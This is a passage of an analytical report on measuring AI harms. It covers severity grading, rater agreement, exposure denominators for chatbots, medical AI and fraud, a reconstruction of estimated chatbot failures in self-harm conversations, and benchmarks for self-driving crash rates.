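1. **Financial loss.** Level 3 covers direct losses from $1 million to $100 million. Both coders choose 3, and would do so even if the police had recovered half the money.
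2. **Toxic or malicious content.** Level 2 runs from "highly offensive content" to harmful misinformation affecting thousands of people. One coder picks level 1, because the video was not offensive and only one person had to believe it. The other picks 2, since the video was certainly malicious.
3. **Privacy.** Level 2 is a breach of identifiable data affecting up to 1,000 people. If the fraudsters worked from public footage, one coder sees no breach and chooses 1. The other reasons that faces and voices are identifiable data, which the executives never agreed to share for this purpose, and chooses 2.
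4. **Everything else.** Nobody reported physical harm, environmental damage, discrimination or any of the remaining harms, so both coders put 1 in the other seven categories.

Psychological harm would be harder to grade. The employee may have been deeply distressed, but a coder relying on news reports can only guess. The tracker's separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm partly allow for this.

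If coders record only the highest grade for each incident, as with MAIS, both give a 3 and their disagreements disappear. The highest grade is therefore more reliable than the full profile, but it omits the detail about privacy and content.

The financial criteria are the clearest of the ten, but they have no grade for a loss of $50 billion, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion. Giudici and colleagues also count ten incidents at level 5 for direct financial harm. It is hard to think of ten AI incidents that each cost at least $100 billion, so either the tracker's criteria are looser than the published ones or some of these grades are wrong.

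### Agreement between people and models

Mylius's spot checks in April 2025 suggested that the model's grade differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that use numbers. The tracker then used an older, longer scale, on which one point represented a smaller difference in severity than it does now.

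The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small but proper test of grading by language models. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and graded each incident in ten categories, which gave 100 pairs of grades. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared the grades from eight language models with the resulting consensus.

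The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a difference of three levels much more than a difference of one. The reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was 0.31, which is usually interpreted as only "fair" and is well below the 0.56 they reached when judging which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied. Several models' agreement with the consensus was 0.31 or higher.

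Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two coders of the Arup fraud gave the same grade in eight categories out of ten, but in seven of those there was no reported harm to grade. Coders who use level 1 that often would agree 64% of the time by chance. In its ordinary, unweighted form, their kappa is:

κ = (0.80 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

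The two imaginary coders would score 0.76 on the weighted measure of agreement, because they never differ by more than one severity level. MIT's reviewers scored 0.31, so they probably disagreed a good deal more.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely language models respond in counselling conversations, shows the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two experts judged whether the counsellor's replies in 100 sample dialogues were harmful, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a model's severity grades, counting level 2 and above as harmful. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The experts just had to say yes or no, which is easier than grading severity.

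MIT's result is encouraging about the models but rather discouraging about the scale, because a model can match two informed people who reach only 0.31 and still be unreliable. The comparison also favours the models a little, since a consensus reached through discussion should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. The pilot covered only ten incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat the human baseline on severity most clearly, but it was also the least consistent of the eight across all the classification tasks, giving the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. The larger study that the MIT team plans could usefully include psychological harm, which was not one of the pilot's ten categories.

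### Can one scale cover every kind of harm?

Bodily injuries have a natural order of severity, because doctors can observe how often people die of each. There is no similar outcome for ranking a broken leg, a stolen pension and a wrongful arrest.

In *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used one five-level scale to grade physical, psychological, economic and rights-based harm in 496 incidents. The level descriptions give only physical examples, such as scratches at level 2, broken bones at level 3 and a lost limb at level 4. One of the incidents was a Google image search for "CEO" that showed eleven rows of men before the first woman, who was a Barbie doll. The coders rated its psychological harm at level 3, the same level as broken bones.

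Some people would accept that comparison and others would find it absurd, and the method offers no way to decide who is right. The three coders agreed well enough to pass the usual threshold for reliability, but they had worked out a shared understanding of the scale beforehand, and people can agree closely on grades that mean very little. The coders put about 41% of the psychological harms at level 4 or 5, compared with 43% of physical harms. The two kinds of harm may be about equally severe when they occur, or coders may spread their grades over whatever scale they have.

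MIT's tracker avoids this problem, since Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in different categories. In practice, though, it is hard to stop people from reading the levels that way. MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm, which only makes sense if the levels are roughly comparable, and they are not. Level 3 covers between 1 and 99 deaths, and also financial losses starting at $1 million. A fraud that costs a company $1 million therefore gets the same grade as a disaster that kills 99 people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, which would make the disaster more than a thousand times worse.

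The published criteria also mix how badly each person suffers with how many people suffer. Under privacy, a leak of 2,000 people's contact details would be level 3, because it involves identifiable data on more than 1,000 people. Spreading intimate images of one person without consent would be level 2. Road-safety agencies avoid this by grading each person's injuries and then counting people. AI databases could do the same when the victims are known.

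The financial levels have the opposite problem, because they ignore who the victim is. A $9,000 loss is graded "negligible", although it could be everything a family has. The $25.6 million loss at level 3 was suffered by a large company that stayed in business.

### Separate scales, life-years or a threshold

One response is to grade physical, financial, psychological and rights-based harm on separate scales, which avoids having to equate a financial loss with a physical injury. Each scale could then use the evidence best suited to its type of harm: medical records for injuries, losses as a share of the victim's income for fraud, and a clinical questionnaire for distress.

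The objection to separate tables is that a regulator with money for one programme must still choose between preventing fraud and preventing self-harm, and the tables leave that comparison to instinct or to whoever lobbies hardest. Attempts to rank harms from ordered grades without setting any exchange rates can also go badly wrong. Giudici and colleagues rightly refuse to average the tracker's grades, since the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. They instead use an index of how concentrated the grades are, and environmental harm ranks highest, at 0.461. But the index is also high when nearly all the incidents are graded at the bottom of the scale, and a category in which every incident was negligible would score 0.462. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, only one incident has ever been graded above negligible for direct environmental damage.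 Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value need not mean greater severity, yet they still suggest that such categories may deserve a closer look, though on this evidence environmental harm has the least need of one in the database.

A **common unit** would make the exchange rates explicit. Road-safety economists already use one for injuries. In the Department of Transportation's guidance, a minor injury has counted as 0.3% of a death, a serious one as 10.5% and a critical one as 59.3%, so that about 333 minor injuries weigh as much as one death. Health researchers use healthy life-years lost:

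life-years lost = years lost to early death + (years of illness × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A person who dies by suicide at 20 and would otherwise have lived another 60 years loses 60 life-years. Six months of moderate depression, which has a weight of about 0.4 in the Global Burden of Disease study, counts as a loss of about 0.2 life-years. On this measure the death is as bad as about 300 such episodes, and an analyst could compare a chatbot that occasionally contributes to suicides with one that makes many users mildly depressed.

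The unit measures only health. Someone who spends a night in a cell after a false facial-recognition match loses almost no healthy life but has suffered a serious wrong. The same is true of people whom software unfairly rejects for jobs. Researchers could create weights for these harms by asking the public to compare them with illnesses, which is roughly how they got the existing weights. But the answers would depend heavily on whom they asked, and a precise-looking total would hide that. The unit seems worth using for deaths, injuries and mental illness, but probably not for violations of rights.

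The third approach is to choose a **severity threshold** above which reporting is nearly complete, and to measure trends only for harms that severe. Road safety researchers often do this with deaths and with serious injuries, which the European Union defines as MAIS 3 or more because people hurt that badly nearly always go to hospital. Studies of self-driving cars likewise compare crashes above several levels of severity. This approach needs no exchange rates, and small changes in people's willingness to report have little effect on the measured trends.

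For AI, however, a severe outcome does not guarantee that anyone records the AI's part in it. A car's role in a fatal crash is obvious, but if someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, there will almost certainly be a death certificate, and perhaps nobody will read the chat log. A severity threshold would make the count of AI-related deaths complete only if coroners routinely checked for AI involvement.

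A severity threshold based on deaths and hospital admissions would also exclude nearly all fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report "serious incidents" but defines them too narrowly to include many harms that most people would call serious. Serious cases are also rare, so random variation can hide a real change for years. The best compromise is probably to keep milder cases on file but measure trends using only cases above a threshold set for each kind of harm. For self-harm, the threshold could be death or hospital treatment, and for fraud, the loss of a fixed share of annual income.

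## Measuring exposure: the denominator of a harm rate

Thresholds like these determine which cases to count, but a rate also needs a measure of exposure, and there is nearly always more than one option. Road-safety agencies mostly use miles travelled. Other measures are just as defensible and can give quite different results.

### Per mile, per hour, per trip or per resident

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 200 die in a year while walking, 400 die in cars and one dies in a plane. These figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly realistic.

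| | Walking | Driving | Flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 400 | 1 |
| Miles | 5 billion | 80 billion | 10 billion |
| Hours | 2 billion | 2.5 billion | 20 million |
| Trips | 5 billion | 8 billion | 10 million |
| Deaths per billion miles | 40 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per million hours | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per 10 million trips | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deaths per million residents | 20 | 40 | 0.1 |

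Walking is the most dangerous way to travel per mile, driving is the most dangerous per hour and per resident, and flying is the most dangerous per trip. Someone choosing how to reach a city 300 miles away should compare deaths per mile. Someone deciding whether to make the journey at all cares about deaths per trip, and a health minister trying to save as many lives as possible wants deaths per resident.

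The denominator also changes how much progress a country seems to have made. American road deaths per mile fell by 64% between 1975 and 2024, but deaths per resident fell by only about 44%, from 20.6 to 11.5 per 100,000, because driving per person rose by 58%. The better measure depends on the value of the extra driving. Travel is useful, so it seems reasonable to accept some risk for it and to count fewer deaths per mile as an improvement. That reasoning doesn't extend to heroin, where fewer overdoses per kilogram sold would not make a drug policy a success. Even with travel, people may respond to safer cars by driving further or faster, and then deaths per mile can fall without anyone's yearly risk falling.

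The same disagreement will come up with chatbots. If a chatbot harms half as many people per conversation as it did a year earlier, but people have four times as many conversations with it, the number of people harmed doubles. Its maker can still truthfully report that the harm rate fell by half.

### Proportional and practical

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide what to base a premium on. Scanlon and colleagues quote the tests that actuaries use to choose this measure. It should be "directly proportional to expected loss", so that doubling the exposure roughly doubles the expected harm. It should also be practical, meaning objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. Miles meet both tests well, although a mile on a wet city street at night is more dangerous than a mile on an empty motorway.

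Few measures of AI use are both easy to count and closely tied to the opportunity for harm. Companies can easily count tokens, the fragments of text they use to measure their models' work. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that models which reason at length before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a slightly better answer. The token count then rises without a matching increase in the opportunity for harm.

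The number of searches officers run is probably the exposure measure most closely related to wrongful arrests from police use of facial recognition, but there is no inventory of searches by state and local police. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of US jurisdictions that use the technology, extrapolated from surveys ending in 2020. This measure counts a city once, whether its officers run three searches a year or thirty thousand. Their estimate rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, while police searches on one commercial service doubled over roughly the same period.

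Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes the same problem in hiring software. Almost every Fortune 500 company uses an applicant tracking system, but employers don't have to disclose how many individual decisions the software shapes, which is the number that matters. Santoro considers self-driving cars the one field of AI where the problem is largely solved. That seems slightly too optimistic, since companies don't have to report their mileage.

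### Three denominators for medical AI

Santoro thinks medicine is the hardest case and offers three candidates for the denominator. Suppose a hospital uses AI in treating 2,000 patients in one month. The AI systems generate 400,000 outputs in total, doctors decide whether to follow 5,000 AI recommendations, and 20 of the patients come to harm. The hospital could report one harm per 20,000 outputs, per 250 decisions or per 100 patients.

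If the denominator is the number of AI outputs, it includes every risk score and alert, even those no doctor sees. Most run in the background, so the count doesn't show how few of them affect anyone. A hospital could double its outputs, and so halve its harm rate, by switching on another background alert that everyone ignores. It would also be very hard to trace a patient's injury to one output among hundreds.

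An AI-assisted decision is a recommendation together with the doctor's response to it. This seems the best of the three denominators on proportionality, because it counts the moments when AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't flag such decisions, although Santoro argues that better logging could fix this. This denominator leaves out alerts that should have appeared but didn't. For example, if software fails to detect a stroke, it makes no recommendation, so there is no decision to count.

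A patient encounter is any visit or stay in which an AI system was active. Hospitals could estimate the number of encounters from existing records, but this measure counts an encounter in which AI scheduled an appointment the same as one in which it diagnosed cancer. As AI spreads into routine administration, the number of encounters grows and the harm rate falls, even if AI becomes no safer in serious uses such as diagnosis.

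Santoro observes that the choice of denominator also implies a view about who is responsible. A rate per output points to the developer, a rate per decision to the doctor and the software together, and a rate per encounter to the hospital. None of these rates can show that AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it. Santoro also wants each rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

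### Users, conversations or risky conversations

The number of users is the easiest figure to find for chatbots. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. But this figure counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a teenager who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night. The mix of users also changes. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), growth spread across age groups in the first quarter of the year and people with typically feminine names made up a growing share of usage. If newer users are less likely than early adopters to be in crisis, harm per user will fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

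The number of conversations measures how much people use the product, but most conversations carry almost no risk of self-harm. If office workers began asking for twice as much help with spreadsheets, the rate of self-harm failures per conversation could fall sharply even if the number of failures stayed the same. Conversations are also an imperfect unit because some risks span more than one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across several chats, where a request looks harmless without the context of what the person wrote on an earlier day.

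Conversations on a risky subject come closest to passing the proportionality test, but this denominator can leave out people whom the chatbot led to the subject. Counting only people who came to a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts, for example, omits anyone whose conversation began with homework and drifted towards suicide because the chatbot encouraged it.

Users at risk of suicide are hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) have such conversations, and a detector finds 90% of them, or 1,350 people. If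 it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, it flags about 2,350 in total, and a company that took this count at face value would report 0.23%. If the false alarms doubled to 0.2%, the figure would be 0.33%.

Outsiders have few ways to check company reports on usage. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), one of several works to use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, notes that these reports never mention erotic chats, which plainly exist. For companion apps, researchers mostly rely on volunteers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) drew on 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 were suitable. Because the donors chose what to share, researchers can use the transcripts to study how the companions respond, but not to estimate how often a subject comes up.

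Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that offers a more promising way to estimate exposure. Three outside research groups each wrote questions for a model to answer about roughly 250,000 randomly sampled conversations, and received only the totals. If one conversation in a thousand concerned suicide, a sample that size would contain about 250 such conversations, enough to estimate the share to within about 12%. Multiplying that share by the total number of conversations would give a denominator. The pilot left out business accounts, and nobody could read the conversations to catch mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question requiring the model to name a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong.

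### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues had only published figures to work with when they tried to answer their question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many conversations on the subject Americans had with chatbots, and how many of those the chatbot handled badly. The calculation has five steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. They filled the gaps with straight lines.
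2. About 18% of those users were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to about 60%. For January 2024, 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 gives 34 million American users of all chatbots. By December 2025 there were about 243 million.
3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every week, which gives about 50,000 risky conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
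4. From OpenAI's test results they estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops follow the release of GPT-5 and a later update to it.
5. They multiplied the conversations by the failure rate for each month and added up the months.

Their totals were about 2.4 million failures in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million failures in 12 million conversations in 2025. A simplified version, with steady growth within each year, comes out very close:

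| Period | Risky conversations (millions) | Failure rate | Failures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

Failures rose by about two-thirds while failures per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. The yearly totals don't show that failures rose and then fell within 2025. On these figures, they peaked in July at about 640,000 a month and dropped to about 120,000 a month in the last quarter, below the 2024 average of 200,000. A comparison of December 2024 with December 2025 would have shown that failures had more than halved. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

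### How much the assumptions matter

Some of the more uncertain inputs hardly affect the failure rate. The total of 243 million weekly users would be about 70% of Americans of all ages, presumably because it double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI's 0.15% is a worldwide figure from October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to Americans from January 2024 onward. It also counts people per week rather than conversations, so someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot five times in a week may count only once. But the same user numbers appear in both the harm and exposure estimates, so they mostly cancel. If the true share were 0.3%, both totals would double and the failure rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

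The final result reflects the failure rates that the researchers entered at step four, weighted by the growth in users. These rates are the weakest part of the estimate, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The real number of failures is therefore probably well below 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test ones, failures would have risen from 240,000 to 400,000.

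The trend would still hold after that correction if the ratio between test failures and real failures stayed the same. There is some evidence that it did in autumn 2025. OpenAI's October update cut the failure rate on its automated self-harm test from 23% to 9%, a fall of 61%, and the company estimates that failures in real traffic fell by 65%.

The earlier drop in the failure rate, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues had to infer GPT-4o's 60% rate, partly from charts and relative figures, and they had no data for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Their rates imply that the October version of GPT-5 gave 87% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but if the clinicians' figure is right and the October model's failure rate was 8%, GPT-4o's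 was about 17%. Failures per conversation would then have fallen only from 17% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, and a modest error elsewhere could turn that fall into a rise.

Extending OpenAI's results to every provider could also mislead, because ChatGPT's share of use was shrinking. If other companies' chatbots had handled 35% of risky conversations from August 2025 and had not improved at all, the total for 2025 would be 5.2 million failures, or 43% of conversations. At least one competitor, Anthropic, did improve its chatbot, Claude. In Anthropic's tests on conversations that had already gone badly, the share of appropriate responses rose from 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Opus 4.5. In longer simulated conversations, it rose from 56% to 86%.

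In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.1 failed to respond appropriately to 3% of single messages that clearly signalled risk, but it failed in 44% or 64% of cases on other tests. An estimate of total failures in real conversations based on these rates would therefore depend heavily on which one the analyst used. Another gap is character platforms such as Character.AI, which grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases, and its characters tend to agree with users. A separate estimate for teenagers or for these platforms might well lead to the opposite conclusion.

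### From two trends to four categories

Mengesha and colleagues turn pairs of estimates like these into four categories, according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

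They also grade the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. In Tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, as in the chatbot estimate. In Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst abstains because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates sets the confidence of the whole classification, which was "medium" for chatbots.

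The self-harm case falls under Mitigating. To express how sure they are, the researchers give each estimate an uncertainty factor, which is 2 for the harm figures and 1.5 for the exposure figures. A factor of 2 around 4 million means a 95% chance that the true value lies between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws random values for all four estimates many times and measures the trends in each draw using logarithms. For the central estimates, these are:

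exposure trend = ln(12 ÷ 4) = 1.10

harm trend = ln(4 ÷ 2.4) = 0.51

harm-per-exposure trend = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59

If either the exposure trend or the harm-per-exposure trend is within 0.05 of zero, the draw counts as Unclassifiable.

The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82.3% of draws and rises in about 13.6%. The 58.6% is not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation, because the researchers adjust the shares so that disagreement about the direction of a trend shows up as uncertainty. They subtract the smaller share of draws from the larger, which leaves 68.8%, and do the same for exposure, which gives almost exactly 100% because exposure nearly always rises. They then multiply the two results, and the four categories share only the product, about 69%. Mitigating and Escalating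 divide it in their original proportions, and the rest of the 100% becomes Unclassifiable.

The score of 58.6% is cautious and depends heavily on the uncertainty factors, which are rough guesses. Raising the factor for harm from 2 to 3 would cut Mitigating to about 39% and raise Unclassifiable to about 49%. The simulation also draws the four estimates independently, although the researchers calculated the harm figures by multiplying the exposure figures by a failure rate. This exaggerates the effect of errors in user numbers, which would cancel because they affect both harm and exposure. The larger doubt is whether test failures resemble real ones, and the simulation accounts for this only through the guessed harm factor of 2.

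The word "Mitigating" may also reassure people more than it should. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it can describe a harm that is large and still growing, as failures were here from one year to the next. They say readers should always look at the underlying totals.

### Incidents per unit of use

In a report on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues tried to build something like deaths per mile for generative AI as a whole. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on AI models, which they count twice. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index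 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

The researchers recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so no single series drives the result. The ratio still may not measure safety, because the number of banned accounts depends partly on how hard a company looks for misuse. The researchers also suspect that journalists increasingly ignore AI failures as these become routine, which would lower the ratio even if nothing got safer.

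The size of the fall in the harm rate depends greatly on which measures of harm and use are compared. Database entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% because spending grew 25-fold, but many of those entries involve consumers unconnected to that spending. Only one comparison, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message, uses the same company for both figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the actions grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. This comparison is probably fairer, although it covers a single year and better detection may have inflated the number of actions. A denominator should at least cover the same people and products as the numerator.

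### Using one kind of event to stand in for exposure

When road-safety researchers have crash records but no mileage data, they can use induced exposure, in which a type of crash that a safety device cannot affect stands in for the amount of driving. As Scanlon and colleagues recount, Kullgren and colleagues used this method to study whether automatic emergency braking prevents collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. They compared those collisions with ones in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the car's own braking system should do little to change.

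Suppose cars with the system were in 60 pedestrian crashes and were struck from behind 300 times, while cars without it had 100 and 250. The relative risk is:

(60 ÷ 300) ÷ (100 ÷ 250) = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5

The system seems to halve the risk, and this estimate requires no mileage data. But a larger analysis that did have mileage found that cars with automatic braking may be struck from behind slightly less often. If the system prevented 10% of those crashes, there would have been 333 without it instead of 300, and the true reduction would be 55%, not 50%. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method would work at all for self-driving cars, because software that does all the driving can affect every type of crash.

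Some AI harms seem to have a usable control. For example, if hospitals adopt software that looks only for strokes on brain scans, researchers could compare missed strokes with missed fractures in those hospitals before and after the change. The software doesn't look for fractures, and both kinds of error should increase with the number of patients. The comparison would fail if doctors began to rush scans that the software had cleared, but researchers could check for that.

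Induced exposure suits general-purpose chatbots poorly, as it does self-driving cars. It would compare database entries about self-harm with entries about, say, invented legal citations, on the assumption that the citations track overall use. But a new model changes both kinds of behaviour at once, lawyers and people discussing suicide are different groups of users, and press interest in the two subjects rises and falls separately. A narrower change, such as adding a banner with helpline numbers, would be easier to study because it leaves other answers unchanged. Even then, the company could count the risky conversations directly, so induced exposure would mainly help outsiders who have no other measure of exposure.

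If banks introduced a check for cloned voices, card fraud might be a poor control, even though the check does not apply to card payments. Criminals who could no longer fool the bank by phone might turn to cards. Card fraud would then rise because of the check, making the check look more effective than it was.

### Harms with an attacker

Criminals also make exposure hard to measure directly, because they don't report their attempts and their targets rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues looked at breaches of large financial firms in Verizon's yearly reports on cyberattacks. About 87% of recorded incidents at these firms in one year were successful breaches, and 96% the next. These figures probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because firms are likely to deal quietly with attacks that fail and call in the investigators who supply Verizon's data only when something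 has gone badly wrong.

The breach counts in the numerator were no more reliable than the denominator. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that contribute data to Verizon change from year to year, and the size of most of the breached financial organisations was unknown. The researchers drew no conclusion about either harm or exposure.

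For deepfake investment scams, Mengesha and colleagues considered dividing by the 249 million American adults who use the internet, any of whom could receive one. This figure is easy to obtain, but it has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it hardly affects the trend. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and complaints per online adult also rose by about half. If scam attempts doubled over the same period, complaints per attempt fell by about a quarter. Nobody knows whether attempts doubled. Security companies publish dramatic figures on the growth of deepfakes, but most of these figures measure something else, such as face-swap attacks or fraudulent calls to call centres. Mengesha and colleagues lean towards thinking that attempts rose faster than losses, but leave the case unclassified.

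The number of people attacked is the right denominator for judging defences against fraud, and the number who could be attacked is a weak substitute. A bank that wants to know whether its warnings work needs to know how many customers heard from a fraudster and how many of those lost money. But the number attacked seems to be the wrong denominator for judging how much harm the public suffers. A mile driven or a conversation with a chatbot usually does someone some good, which is why we tolerate some harm per mile or per conversation. A scam attempt does its target no good. If criminals send ten times as many fake videos and rob twice as many people, the rate per attempt falls by 80%, but the public is worse off. For fraud, victims per resident is the better headline figure, and the census already includes its denominator.

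## Comparing a rate with a benchmark: self-driving cars

Even with a well-chosen denominator, a rate must be compared with a benchmark to show whether an AI system makes people safer. The benchmark is the rate expected under comparable conditions without the system, or with an alternative to it. For example, Waymo's self-driving taxis have had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which should be compared with the rate human drivers would have had on the same streets. Self-driving cars have a more obvious benchmark than any other AI system. Human drivers do the same job on the same roads, and public agencies have counted their crashes and miles for decades, so the methods used for road injuries apply almost unchanged.

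### What makes a benchmark fair

A fair benchmark covers the places where the system drives. According to Waymo's safety page, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the rate for human drivers there but only 66% below the rate for those in Phoenix.

The benchmark should also cover the same kinds of roads and vehicles. Waymo publishes results only for surface streets, so its benchmark leaves out freeways, where crashes per mile are rarer. It also leaves out lorries and buses. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that 41% of Waymo's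 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Either Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, as taxis tend to, or they do relatively worse in the dark, but nobody can tell which without mileage by hour.

The severity threshold has to mean the same thing for self-driving and human-driven cars. Self-driving companies report minor contacts that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counting only crashes in which a vehicle needed towing makes self-driving cars look worse than they are, because the operator has to collect a self-driving car whenever it cannot resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a broken sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car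 needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the self-driving car is usually standing still when the other hits it. Airbag deployment is a better threshold because airbags go off in a hard enough impact whoever is driving.

The benchmark should also count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A self-driving car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, but an analyst who compared its record with crashes per mile would conclude that it was twice as dangerous. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

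### Crash reports without miles

The crash data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025, and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies to named companies and covers crashes on public roads, with the 30-second limit described earlier.

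Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag went off. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. Less serious self-driving crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are also included if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

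The $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any damage, and Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the crashes they examined from 2021 to 2024 were too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. A plot of reports over time will therefore show a break in mid-2025 that doesn't reflect a change in safety.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* still does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure. The counts are even less reliable for driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge. Private owners drive most of these cars, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, while others receive data from the car almost at once. A manufacturer with better data links will therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

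Jang used the reports without any mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the self-driving car ran into the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into it, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. This method includes every company. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure was 14 per 100, though with so few crashes it could be anywhere from 0 to 45. But the mix of crash types cannot show whether a car is safe, because a car that had twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix as they do.

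### Three crashes instead of 58

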